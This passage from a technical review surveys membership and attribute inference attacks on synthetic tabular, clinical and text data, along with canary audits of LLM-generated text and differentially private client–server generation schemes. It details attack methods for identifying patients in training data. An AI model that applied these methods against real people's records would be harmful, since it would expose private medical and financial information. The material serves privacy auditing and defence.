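The choice of distance measure can substantially change an attack's success rate. *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data* (Tucker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five versions of a distance attack on synthetic data made from cancer patients' gene activity, none of which used the generator. When every gene counted equally, the attack caught 38.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Removing the broad patterns that account for most of the variation between patients raised this to 59.7%, because those patterns are common to many people and so reveal little about who was in the dataset. A hospital that ran only the equal-weight version would have underestimated the leak by about a third.

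### Why rare records are more exposed

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 200 of them are retired women with high blood pressure. If one more such woman joins, the generator should produce about 201 such rows in every 1,000. Random sampling alone moves that count by about 13 in either direction, so the server can't detect the change.

Now suppose that only one patient is a teenager with Huntington's disease. If a generator reproduces the hospital's frequencies, each row has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing this combination, and 1,000 rows will include it at least once about 63% of the time. If the teenager had not been a patient, it would not appear. A server that infers the teenager was a patient whenever such a row appears will therefore detect a real patient about 63% of the time and make almost no false accusations. With 10,000 rows, the detection rate rises to nearly 100%. Real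 generators blur rare combinations to some extent, which weakens the signal, but the contrast between the two patients remains.

An attack's average accuracy over a dataset can hide the risk to the most isolated people. The attack that used similar real records was right 77.1% of the time about the ten most isolated people in a dataset of 1,000. If it did no better than guessing on the other 990, as Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso's tests on random records suggest, its average accuracy would be 50.3%.

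Annamalai and colleagues note that attacks on a small minority may matter little if the attacker cannot precisely identify who is vulnerable. Guépin and colleagues found their ten targets by measuring how far each record was from its five nearest neighbours in the real data, which a server does not have. But the server could estimate how isolated a record is from S or from public statistics. In a hospital, the isolated records will often belong to people with rare diseases, who can be picked out without any calculation.

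### The MIDST competition

These experiments used small datasets and older generators. The MIDST competition tested diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from records and then generate new ones from pure noise. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, ran the competition from December 2024 to February 2025. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

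The organisers trained each diffusion model on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. For 30 of the models, they revealed which transactions were in the training data so that participants could develop their attacks. For the 20 models that decided the ranking, participants had to pick out the training transactions from a set in which they made up half. The organisers ranked entries by their true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, where guessing scores 10%. They received more than 700 submissions from 71 participants.

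| Data and access | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| One table, with the generator's parameters | 46% | 39% |
| One table, synthetic data only | 25% | 22% |
| Linked tables, with the generator's parameters | 35% | None clearly above chance |
| Linked tables, synthetic data only | 23% | 20% |

Keeping the generator in-house therefore removed more than half, but not all, of the winner's advantage over guessing on a single table. The 25% figure is the relevant one for a server that receives a synthetic upload.

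A false positive rate of 10% is lenient. If 1% of the people a server checks are members, the earlier formula implies that about 4% of accusations would be correct for the attack that scored 46%, and about 2.5% for the one that scored 25%. The competition showed that the generators leak, but an attacker with these rates could not confidently name the bank's customers. However, each test concerned one transaction, and the bank's records contain nearly 200 per client. A server that knew several of a client's transactions could combine the evidence from them.

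Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) won all four tracks and describe their approach in *Winning the MIDST Challenge*. They first tried SecMI, an established attack on image diffusion models, but it did little better than guessing on tables. Their own attack uses the fact that a diffusion model usually removes noise more accurately from records it trained on. They add known noise to a candidate record, have the model predict that noise, and measure the error.

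The attack's success depends heavily on which random noise it adds. With one arbitrary choice, it caught about 25% of members. With the best of 1,000 choices it caught 36%, but a real attacker would not know which choice was best. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the error for 300 noise samples at each of seven noise levels, and trained a small neural network to infer membership from all 2,100 numbers, which caught 45% of members. Anyone who had tested these generators with SecMI alone would have concluded that they were safe.

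For the tracks without parameters, the team trained its own diffusion model on the synthetic data and measured the errors on that model instead. Any server that holds S can do the same.

TabSyn, one of the generators in the competition, remains largely untested. It compresses each record into a short list of numbers and applies diffusion to those. Most participants attacked TabDDPM, which works on the records directly, and the few who attacked both did better on TabDDPM. *FERMI* (2026) also found TabSyn less vulnerable to the attack it used. Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether compression protects people or researchers have spent less effort on attacking TabSyn. They point out that the SecMI paper treated models of this kind only as an extension, so the low scores for TabSyn may partly reflect attacks that were not built for it.

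### Training size, training length and the number of synthetic records

After the competition, the Vector Institute worked with Accenture, EY, Hitachi Rail and Unilever to find out what makes the leak larger or smaller. The institute's *Privacy Potions for Production* applies the winning attack to ClavaDDPM, an improved version of TabDDPM, again using the bank's transactions. The table shows the attack's true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate.

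| Source records | With parameters | As many synthetic as source records | Ten times as many | One million synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 34% | 48% | 48% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 24% | 33% | 35% |
| 50,000 | 19% | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 10% | 11% | 12% |

For the smaller datasets, sending ten times as many synthetic records removed much of the protection gained by withholding the generator. At 10,000 source records, the attack on the larger synthetic dataset reached 48%, compared with 57% for an attacker who had the generator's parameters. At 100,000 source records, the number of synthetic records hardly affected the attack's success.

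Training length had an equally strong effect. The researchers trained on 20,000 records for different numbers of steps:

| Training steps | With parameters | Synthetic data only |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 50,000 | 26.0% | 11.3% |
| 200,000 | 42.5% | 20.0% |
| 500,000 | 51.5% | 27.8% |

At 50,000 training steps, the attack on the synthetic data was barely better than guessing, even though the parameters already revealed a good deal. The shorter training did not make the data much less useful, since models trained on these synthetic records predicted real values within about one percentage point of models trained on real records. A hospital that uploads only synthetic data could therefore gain a lot of privacy by stopping early. A smaller network also lowered the attack's success, from 43.0% to 24.5% with the parameters and from 25.2% to 13.4% without them. Making the network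 larger than the default changed little.

These results don't fully separate the effect of dataset size from that of training length. The training settings stayed fixed while the number of source records varied, so a generator trained on 100,000 records processed each one a fifth as often as a generator trained on 20,000. The larger datasets may have leaked less partly for this reason.

The white paper advises organisations to collect more data on the grounds that this improves both privacy and usefulness, but its own results on usefulness are mixed. Several statistical measures improved with more source records. But in one test, models trained on synthetic data to predict numerical columns did almost as well as models trained on real data when the generator had 20,000 source records, about 11% worse when it had 50,000, and 12% worse when it had 100,000. Another test found a gap of only about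 3% at 50,000. Undertrained generators could explain the larger losses, in which case some of the gain in privacy came at the expense of accuracy.

*On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to a second generator, TabDiff, and to more than 100,000 records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. Longer training and more synthetic records again increased the leak, and more source records reduced it. Processing more records in each training step made ClavaDDPM leak more to the winning attack but generally made TabDiff leak less, and the researchers do not know why. Distance-based safety scores often did not change as the attacks became more successful.

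Participants in MIDST had more help than most servers would, including 30 solved examples from the same bank, but follow-up experiments suggest that this help was not essential. An attacker with one shadow model instead of 50 scored 42.3% with parameters and 24.1% without, about three points lower in each case. When the attacker's own data came from a later period than the bank's, or had half its columns replaced or scrambled, the attacker still scored at least 41% with parameters.

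Poor guesses about the generator's training weakened the attack more. When the attacker trained its shadow models for only 5,000 steps, while the bank had trained its generator for 200,000, the attack's success rate without the generator's parameters fell from 25.2% to 10.6%. But training the shadow models for too long, or making them too large, did not reduce its success. An attacker who doesn't know the settings can therefore train large shadow models for a long time, so a hospital gains little by keeping its settings secret.

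### Inferring a missing attribute

A server may already know that someone was a patient and try to learn the diagnosis. Annamalai and colleagues tested this kind of attack using linear reconstruction, a technique previously used against published statistics. Their attacker has S and knows every column except one for everyone in the source records. The missing column is binary, such as whether a patient has a certain condition.

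For example, suppose the server knows of three patients over 60: Ana, a woman from the north of the city; Carla, a woman from the south; and Ben, a man from the north. In the synthetic data, half of the women over 60 have the condition, and so does everyone over 60 from the north. If the real data follow the same pattern, Ana and Ben both have the condition, and exactly one of Ana and Carla has it, so Carla does not. The server learns all three diagnoses without finding a copy of anyone's record.

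The synthetic frequencies are only approximate, so in practice the equations conflict. The attacker looks for the values *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ that fit them best overall:

$$\min_{t}\ \sum_j\big|\hat r_j-Q_j(X,t)\big|,\qquad 0\le t_i\le 1 .$$

Here X stands for the columns the attacker knows, *Q*_j(X, *t*) is the frequency of the *j*th combination of values if the guesses *t* are correct, and *r̂*_j is the attacker's estimate of that frequency from S. Finally, the attacker rounds each *t*ᵢ to 0 or 1. The attack worked best with combinations of three columns, one of them the secret. It improved by up to 10 percentage points when the attacker used S only to estimate the share of women over 60 who had the condition, then multiplied that share by the real proportion of women over 60, which the attacker already knew.

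An attacker's correct guess might reflect a general pattern rather than a leak. Annamalai and colleagues rule this out by replacing the target's secret value with a random bit before the generator runs. An attacker who then guesses right more than half the time must be using information from the target's record.

The experiments used samples of 1,000 records from two datasets. The secret column was sex in Californian census data and, in San Francisco fire department calls, whether the call involved an advanced life support unit. The targets were chosen at random from records that were unique in their known columns, rather than being outliers chosen for their vulnerability. The attack did best against RAP, a generator that measures selected marginals and adjusts its synthetic rows until they match. When RAP released a million synthetic records, the attack guessed the secret value correctly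 87.4% of the time on the census data and 94.8% on the fire calls. Accuracy was between 65% and 73% with 1,000 synthetic records, and about 55% with 100.

The finding that random records are safe therefore does not hold for every generator or every attack. This attack succeeds if RAP reproduces enough frequencies accurately, which is what users want from synthetic data, even if RAP memorises no one. The attack failed against CTGAN, a generative adversarial network, no matter how many records CTGAN released, but CTGAN's frequencies were also inaccurate. No generator without a formal guarantee kept both the average relative error in frequencies below 20% and the attacker's accuracy below 60%.

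The attack requires the server to know every column except the diagnosis for every patient, and few servers would. But a hospital could accidentally supply that knowledge if it had earlier published the same table with only the diagnosis removed.

### Linked tables

Hospitals usually split their records across linked tables, such as one with a row per patient and another with a row per visit, and some newer generators produce these tables together. The visit records should help an attacker, or at least do no harm, since the attacker can ignore them. Yet in MIDST, when attackers had access to the generator's parameters, only the winner clearly beat guessing on linked tables, and it ignored the additional tables. Its attack caught 35% of members, while the other entries scored near chance against the same generators, so their low scores were due to weak attacks rather than safe data.

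*Finding Connections* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2026) shows that attacks on single rows can miss leaks that appear only when a person's rows are considered together. In an artificial example, every customer in the training data has 100 transactions and everyone else has one, but the individual rows look alike. Standard attacks on single rows do no better than guessing. The researchers' attack uses a neural network to convert each person and all their linked rows into one list of numbers, then measures the distance to the nearest synthetic person. It separates members from non-members almost perfectly.

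They then trained three generators on 1,000 people or other units from each of three real databases, and the attacker had only the synthetic tables. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, which here means one false accusation, the attacks had these true positive rates:

| Generator | California census: single rows → linked rows | Airbnb: single rows → linked rows | Airline customers: single rows → linked rows |
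|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM | 1% → 9% | 1% → 1% | 8% → 21% |
| RelDiff | 1% → 17% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 0% |
| RealTabFormer | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 2% → 1% |

The improvements are large in some cases, although the 9% figure varied greatly between runs. For ClavaDDPM on the census data, the attack on single rows had a higher AUC (0.79 against 0.69) but confidently identified far fewer people.

Ward and colleagues warn against treating RealTabFormer as safe, even though it appears to be, because it reproduced the links between tables poorly. On the airline data, it scored 0.06 out of 1 for preserving the number of linked rows per customer. If the generator has lost this structure, an attack cannot exploit it, but the hospital also loses part of what it wanted to study.

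That explanation does not work for RelDiff on the airline data. Its fidelity scores were between 0.93 and 1.00, yet the attack did no better than guessing. The data may be safe, or the attack may have missed the leak. In one run of ClavaDDPM on the census data, the full attack caught 5% of members at the 0.1% rate, but 28% when the researchers used only the part of its representation that describes the linked rows. An attacker would not know in advance which part to use, but the difference shows how much the full attack can miss. The attack also uses no reference data or knowledge of the generator, so a better-informed server might do better.

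### Clinical time series

Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) report the most reassuring result in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*. They trained four types of generator on intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. Each stay had nine variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, measured at 288 points in time. They produced 20,000 synthetic stays from each generator, then applied several density attacks and one that trains a classifier to distinguish synthetic from real records. Once a generator had more than 500 stays to train on, every attack performed at chance level, both on the time series and on synthetic patient attributes such as age and sex. The researchers conclude that such data can count as anonymous under conditions that a hospital can verify.

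Some features of the study support this. The attacks did work on generators trained on very few stays, especially the diffusion model, so they could detect overfitting. Reference records from other hospitals worked about as well as records from the same database, so a shortage of suitable data does not explain the failures. The researchers left out attacks that need the generator's parameters, which is reasonable for a server that receives only S.

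They also tested each attack on the real training records in place of the synthetic ones. If an attack can't recognise members even then, its failure on synthetic data is not evidence of privacy. On the time series, the classifier attack and one version of DOMIAS failed this check when there were more than 250 stays, and another attack did no better than chance at 16,000. The remaining attacks passed, so their failure on the synthetic data is good evidence that the generators did not produce close copies of typical patients.

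It is much weaker evidence that the data are anonymous. The study did not try shadow generators, which Guépin and colleagues had used successfully with only S and knowledge of the generator. It reports only averages over all patients, which can hide a few exposed ones. It also leaves out attribute inference because, it argues, a generator that resists membership inference makes it harmless. That would be true if no membership attack could succeed, but the experiments show only that the attacks tested did not. Zhumagambetov and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the risk and expect the safety margin to shrink as attacks improve.

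The threshold of 500 does not apply to synthetic tables in general, because the MIDST generators leaked after training on 20,000 transactions. It may not hold for intensive-care data either. Before running most of the density attacks, the researchers compressed each time series to the 40 patterns that explain 99% of the variation between stays. Tucker and colleagues instead improved their attack on gene data by discarding the dominant patterns and keeping the rest. Repeating the intensive-care tests with that change would be an easy way to check whether the compression had hidden a leak.

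## Planted-record tests of synthetic text

Free text, such as a discharge letter, has no columns, so a server can't count matching rows as it would in a synthetic table. Researchers usually test synthetic text with planted records, called canaries, instead. They add a random half of the canaries to the private records and check whether an attacker who sees only the synthetic text can tell which ones were added.

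Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, ran the first detailed tests of this kind on text from large language models. Their pipeline resembles what a hospital would do before a synthetic upload:

1. They fine-tune Mistral-7B, a publicly available language model, on private texts with labels. Each training example pairs a text with a prompt that names its label, such as a positive film review.
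2. They give the fine-tuned model the same prompts, and it writes as many synthetic texts as there were private ones.
3. They keep the model and give the attacker only the synthetic texts.

Meeus and colleagues used 43,296 film-review excerpts and 120,000 news articles. Their slides show a real review that reads "two guys who desperately want to be quentin tarantino when they grow up" and a synthetic one that reads "one of the most enjoyable romantic comedies of the year". For each test they prepared 1,000 test records, called canaries, most of them 50 words long, and planted about half. They repeated each planted canary several times, usually 12 or 16, to make the leak large enough to study.

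### How the attack scores a canary

The more successful version of the attack fits a very simple language model, called a bigram model, to the synthetic text. It estimates the probability that word *b* comes after word *a* by counting:

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{C(ab)+1}{C(a)+V},$$

where C counts occurrences in the synthetic text and V is the size of the vocabulary. The canary's score is the product of these probabilities over all its pairs of adjacent words.

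For example, suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and "purple" occurs 50 times in the synthetic text. If "stethoscope" follows it four times, the pair has a probability of 5/10,050. If "stethoscope" never follows it, the probability is 1/10,050. A canary that contains "purple stethoscope" therefore scores five times higher in the first case.

In the other version, the attacker measures how similar the canary is to each synthetic text, either by the words they share or by their meaning as a neural network represents it, and averages the 25 highest similarities.

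A canary made of common words will score highly whether or not it was in the private data, so the attacker calibrates the score with four shadow models. The attacker trains two with the canary and two without, then generates a synthetic dataset from each. The canary's score is divided by its average score on those four datasets. If "purple stethoscope" has a probability of 5/10,050 in two of the datasets and 1/10,050 in the other two, the average is 3/10,050. The calibrated score is then about 1.7 for a planted canary and 0.3 for an absent one.

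Meeus and colleagues trained each shadow model on the actual private dataset plus a selection of canaries. A real server couldn't do this, because it would need the records the hospital is withholding. The researchers allow the attacker this advantage because they want to measure a near-worst case.

### What the synthetic text revealed

The table gives the AUC for canaries planted 12 times. The surprising texts came from Mistral-7B, set to choose unlikely words.

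| Canaries | Attacker queries the fine-tuned model | Synthetic text, bigram model | Synthetic text, shared words | Synthetic text, similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Surprising film reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| Ordinary news | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| Surprising news | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

An attacker who could query the model identified the canaries almost perfectly. The attack was much weaker without access to the model, but the synthetic text still leaked information about the canaries. Meeus and colleagues varied the number of copies of a canary and found that it had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

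The synthetic text contained almost no copied passages. In one test on film reviews, an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs occurred somewhere in the synthetic dataset when the canary had been in the training data, compared with 28.0 when it hadn't. Runs of eight words from a canary hardly ever appeared in either case. A hospital that searched its synthetic letters for copied sentences would find none, but a server could still detect the small shifts in word frequencies.

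### Why a memorised string can leave no trace

Researchers who audit language models often plant random strings, called canaries, in the training data, because a model that trains on them has to memorise them exactly. Meeus and colleagues found that random canaries work badly when the attacker has only synthetic text. They used perplexity to measure how unpredictable a canary was. A perplexity of 31 means that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is, on average, as hard for a language model as choosing between 31 equally likely tokens. Random strings have a perplexity of about 100,000.

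The attack on the fine-tuned model became steadily more accurate as perplexity rose. The attack on the synthetic text improved at first, then got worse, and did about as well as guessing on random strings.

The model can repeat a memorised string only if it first writes the beginning. Suppose one synthetic review in 1,000 opens with the same few words as a canary, and memorisation raises the chance of the canary's odd next word from 0.1% to 10%. Among 43,000 synthetic reviews, about 43 will share the opening, and about four of those will continue with the odd word. If the model had not been trained on the canary, probably none would. If the canary instead opens with random characters that the model would write once in a billion reviews, the rest of the string will almost certainly not appear, even if the model has memorised it thoroughly.

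Random strings can also fail earlier, because the model doesn't memorise them. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with the small version of its Gemma 3 language model in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. When fine-tuning could change fewer parameters, canaries had to be less random for the model to memorise them well.

### Canaries that start like ordinary text

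Meeus and colleagues designed canaries with an ordinary opening and a surprising ending. They took the opening from a real text held back from training and had Mistral-7B write the rest at a high temperature, which makes it pick unlikely words more often. The opening makes the trained model more likely to start generating similar text, and the ending gives it something distinctive to memorise. They kept the overall perplexity at 31 and varied only the length of the opening.

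| Length of ordinary opening | Film reviews: AUC | Film reviews: caught at 1% false positives | News: AUC | News: caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 8.1% | 0.692 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.715 | 5.7% | 0.646 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 0.725 | 6.9% | 0.716 | 6.9% |
| 30 | 0.760 | 6.9% | 0.710 | 5.5% |
| Entire text | 0.741 | 10.1% | 0.676 | 3.9% |

A mixed canary had the highest AUC on both datasets, but this is weaker evidence for the design than it seems. With about 500 planted canaries and 500 absent ones, chance alone can move an AUC by 0.02 or 0.03. The improvement from 0.673 to 0.760 on film reviews is too large to be chance alone, but most of the other improvements are not. The entirely ordinary reviews were also only 30 words long, and longer texts are easier to memorise. At a false positive rate of 1%, which matters more for claiming confidently that a record was used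 in training, the mixed canaries did no better than the alternatives.

### Training a further model on the synthetic text

A bigram model sees only pairs of adjacent words, so it misses most of what a text contains. Mitchell and colleagues replaced it with a full language model. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on emails from Enron, the American energy company, with 3,000 canaries mixed in, and had it write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma 3 on the synthetic emails. The attack scores a canary by how much this second round of training raised its probability:

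$$s(c)=\log P(c\mid\theta_{\text{attack}})-\log P(c\mid\theta_{\text{public}}).$$

θ_attack is the model trained on the synthetic emails, and θ_public is the same model before that training. The attacker needs no shadow models or private data.

Most of their canaries were emails that Gemma 3 itself wrote at different temperatures. At a temperature of 2, an email may start sensibly and then turn into nonsense, like the mixed canaries that Meeus and colleagues built deliberately. The table shows the share of canaries caught at a 1% false positive rate when each appeared ten times in the training data.

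| Canaries | Bigram model | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ordinary opening, surprising ending | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Machine-written, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Machine-written, temperature 2 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The bigram attack found almost nothing, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Mitchell and colleagues ran it without shadow models, so its scores were not corrected for canaries made of common words, whereas their own score corrects for this by subtracting the public model's probability.

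The paper's pseudocode lists the canaries among the inputs for fine-tuning the attack model, which would make the test circular. The paper's text describes training on synthetic emails alone, and the results fit that description better, because when the researchers attacked a model trained directly on ten copies of their high-temperature canaries, they identified every canary.

That perfect score also shows how much protection came from withholding the generator. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that withholding it gave significant but far from complete privacy. They could even recover some of the planted text from the attack model. Given the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next ten, the model completed noticeably more of the planted canaries than of the absent ones, so a server that knew the start of a letter might sometimes learn what came next.

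All the information the attack model held about the source records was already in the synthetic emails, but fine-tuning combined many weak traces into one set of parameters, where they could be found with a simple query. If a hospital pays a server to train a language model on its synthetic letters, that training will also give the server the attack model.

Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2025), in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, also warn of hidden dangers in fine-tuning language models on generated text. They test the resulting models for membership inference and leaks of personal details. However, when such a model produces someone's phone number, the number may not have come from the source records. A public language model has memorised parts of the web pages and documents it was first trained on, and later fine-tuning can lead it to reproduce them.

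*Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (2024) proposes an attack that deliberately makes a model reveal more of its training data. The attacker generates text with the model and uses a detector to estimate how likely each passage is to be machine-written. The attacker treats the passages that seem least machine-written as probable training data, then fine-tunes the model to favour similar text. This requires access to the model itself, so a hospital that uploads its generator is at risk. A server that receives only synthetic text could attack its own models, but this would expose what those models had memorised, which may be unrelated to the hospital.

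The source of a leak can be hard to establish. Maurya's *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs* describes synthetic financial documents made from public company filings with a formal privacy guarantee. The documents still appeared to leak private information, and Maurya asks whether it came from the filings or from the base model's earlier training. Canaries avoid this problem because if a model gives planted canaries higher probabilities than similar ones that were not planted, the planting must have caused the difference.

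### From canaries to real records

Canary results, like other attack results, are lower bounds on what a pipeline can leak under the test conditions. They don't show how often ordinary people's records leak, because researchers choose the conditions to make leakage visible. In the Enron experiment, the canaries, each copied ten times, together made up 6.4% of the training data. If the generator reproduced that mix, about 6,400 of its 100,000 emails would imitate canaries, or roughly two for each one planted. With three copies instead of ten, the language-model attack caught at most 2.8% of any type of canary at a 1% false positive rate. One patient's letter among hundreds of thousands would normally have much less influence, though a patient with many admissions might have nearly the same medical history in every letter.

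In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) tested real records that appeared only once. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and made 100 synthetic datasets for each setting, about half of them from training data that included a target record. They scored the target in 32 ways, from shared phrases to distances between embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). They also ran the attacks from *The Canary's Echo* on the same data. The table gives the best result from each set of attacks for unusual records, without differential privacy.

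| Source records | Size of collection | AUC, attacks from *The Canary's Echo* | AUC, best of the 32 scores | Members caught at up to 5% false positives, best of the 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online posts about drug side effects | 5,102 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 53% |
| Financial news | 3,876 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 34% |
| EU legal documents | 4,942 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 61% |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 604 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 14% |

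Sun and colleagues note that their highest AUCs exceed those that Meeus and colleagues reported for canaries planted 12 or more times. The difference in collection size probably explains part of this gap, because one record among 5,000 makes up about as large a share of the data as 12 copies among 43,000.

These are also the best of 32 scores in hindsight, and a server wouldn't know in advance which to use. The strongest results don't depend much on that choice, since an attack that selected and combined scores without seeing the test data still reached AUCs of 0.76 to 0.79. Weaker results are harder to interpret because, with about 50 members and 50 non-members per test, the best of 32 useless scores could reach an AUC close to 0.6 by luck. This applies to two other generators Sun and colleagues tested, which guide a language model without fine-tuning it and had best AUCs of only 0.58 to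 0.64 even with no privacy noise. It also applies to most of the results with differential privacy, which lowered the best AUCs for the fine-tuned generator to 0.65 or less.

Unusual records were easier to detect than randomly chosen ones in some types of text but not in others. For posts about drug side effects, the AUC was about 0.8 for both. For legal documents, Sun and colleagues tested both types of record against the same non-members, and the attack identified 50% of the unusual records and 12% of the random ones at a 5% false positive rate. Discharge summaries leaked least overall, but among patients with at least eight of the recorded conditions, the AUC rose to 0.77 and the attack identified 28% of members.

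Sun and colleagues tested whether features of the records, including length, rare phrases and distance from typical texts, could predict which ones would be exposed. None predicted exposure well enough to help a hospital find and remove those letters in advance, but the groups of records were small, so the tests could have missed a moderate correlation. They recommend attacking each synthetic dataset before release, because different generators often leaked different records.

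## Tests of differentially private generation between client and server

Most of the generators in these attacks had no formal privacy guarantee. A hospital can get one by training its generator with differential privacy. But the best generators are large, and a hospital that rents a server usually can't train one itself. Researchers have therefore designed systems in which the data holders do a small amount of work on the private records and the server does most of the computing.

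In *KnowledgeSG* by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) and *RewardDS* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), the hospital trains a small generator with DP-SGD and uploads it. In *PrE-Text* by Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), the server proposes texts and the data holders cast noisy votes on them. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* by Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), the data holders send summaries of their images, and the server uses these summaries to generate new images.

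| System | What the server sees | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| KnowledgeSG | The trained generator, all the text made with it, and the finished model | One training example, such as a question and its answer |
| RewardDS | Two trained models, all the text made with them, and the finished model | One training example, at a total ε of 16 |
| PrE-Text | Noisy vote totals for all data holders together | All the texts of one data holder, at ε = 1.29 or 7.58 |
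| Hoefler and colleagues | Exact totals of the summaries, and the number of images in each class | The content of one image but not its class, and only against people who see the results after the server has added noise |

### Uploading a small generator

KnowledgeSG works as follows.

1. The hospital fine-tunes the language model Llama 2 7B on its questions and answers with DP-SGD. It trains only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, which takes up 33 MB compared with 26 GB for the full model.
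2. The server attaches the adapter to its own copy of Llama 2 and has the model write new questions.
3. A model specialised in medicine, also on the server, discards irrelevant questions and answers the rest.
4. The server trains the hospital's model further on these questions and answers, then returns it.

The hospital could instead generate the text itself and upload only that. Wang and colleagues prefer to upload the adapter, partly because synthetic text might reveal the approximate distribution of the private data. But the server uses the adapter to generate such text, so it learns the distribution anyway and also holds the generator. Both options have the same formal guarantee, but in practice attacks on text alone have been much weaker than attacks on the model that generated it.

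KnowledgeSG's filtering step may fall outside its differential privacy guarantee. To avoid leaks, the system removes synthetic questions that are too similar to a private record. The paper describes this as part of the server's work, but the server would need the private records to make the comparison. If the hospital did the filtering instead, the list of questions to keep would also be computed from those records, and the adapter's guarantee would not cover it.

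Wang and colleagues tested privacy by hiding a name in each training record and having a model choose the right one from 64 candidates. A model trained on the medical records without protection chose correctly 97.1% of the time. The KnowledgeSG model chose correctly 0.87% of the time, below the 1.56% expected from guessing. But a method that only prompts a model for synthetic text, without differential privacy, scored 1.46%. The test shows that neither method's finished model had memorised the names, but it barely distinguishes methods with a privacy guarantee from those without one. It also doesn't test whether the server could use the adapter to infer which records were in the training data.

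### Two uploads at epsilon 8

Text from a small private generator is often incoherent or incomplete, and RewardDS is designed to filter out the bad examples. The hospital trains a generator, which writes questions and answers, and a reward model, which scores answers. Each has half a billion parameters. The reward model is trained to score the hospital's real answers and the trained generator's answers higher than those of an untrained model.

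The hospital uploads the generator and the reward model to the server. The generator writes several answers to each question, and the server keeps the best answer to each and trains a seven-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring examples. This larger model then rewrites the answers using feedback from the generator, and the reward model selects again.

Both uploaded models were trained on the same records, so their privacy losses add up. Each has ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for a total of ε = 16 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Ignoring δ, one record can change the probability of a given pair of models by a factor of up to about 8.9 million, compared with 2,981 for one model.

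Wang and colleagues write that, by the definition of differential privacy, "adversaries cannot infer any private data" from the two models. The definition does not support this claim. Suppose a server wrongly accuses only one non-member in ten million. The formula that limits attacks then gives

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{16}\cdot 10^{-7}+2\cdot 10^{-5}\approx 0.89 .$$

The guarantee thus permits an attack that identifies 89% of members and almost never mistakes a non-member for a member. For one model at ε = 8, an attack with the same false positive rate could identify at most about 0.03% of members.

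Actual leakage is probably much lower. If each training run leaked only as much as a single addition of Gaussian noise with the same ε and δ, the two models together would allow a true positive rate of about 23% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 8% for one model. The advertised total of 16 does not guarantee that limit, though, and 23% would still be a serious leak.

The hospital may not need to give the reward model so much ε. When the researchers split a total ε of 16 into 15 for the generator and 1 for the reward model, the results were better than when the generator got all 16. Giving the reward model a larger share brought only small further gains. The hospital might therefore keep the generator at ε = 8 and train the reward model at ε = 1, for a total of 9, although the paper does not report a test of this.

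The next table compares RewardDS with other methods. All the methods that used a privacy budget had the same one. ROUGE-L measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer's. The code score is the percentage of programming problems solved on the first attempt.

| Method | Medical answers, ROUGE-L | Financial answers, ROUGE-L | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model without the private data | 11.5 | 11.7 | 18.8 |
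| Small model trained and used locally | 15.5 | 10.2 | 28.3 |
| DP-Generation: train on all the synthetic text | 10.9 | 11.2 | 25.5 |
| DP-Instruct: filter by similarity to private text | 8.4 | 10.8 | 26.3 |
| KnowledgeSG | 10.7 | 12.3 | 23.9 |
| RewardDS | 17.0 | 15.0 | 32.4 |

RewardDS scored highest on all three tasks, but its lead was very small on some other measures. With ten attempts at each programming problem, it solved 50.0%, while KnowledgeSG solved 49.6%.

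On medical answers and code, a small model that never left the client did better than every uploading method except RewardDS. With the other methods, the client would have accepted a privacy risk and got a worse model. The comparison does not include the large model trained on the real records, so it doesn't show how much the privacy guarantee reduces quality. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether a medical answer is correct.

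### Voting on the server's texts

PrE-Text is for text spread over many people's phones, and it assumes an honest-but-curious server. It builds on an earlier method for images called private evolution. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends every phone the same candidate texts, at most 2,048 of them, as lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. For each private text, the phone finds the closest candidate and gives it one vote.
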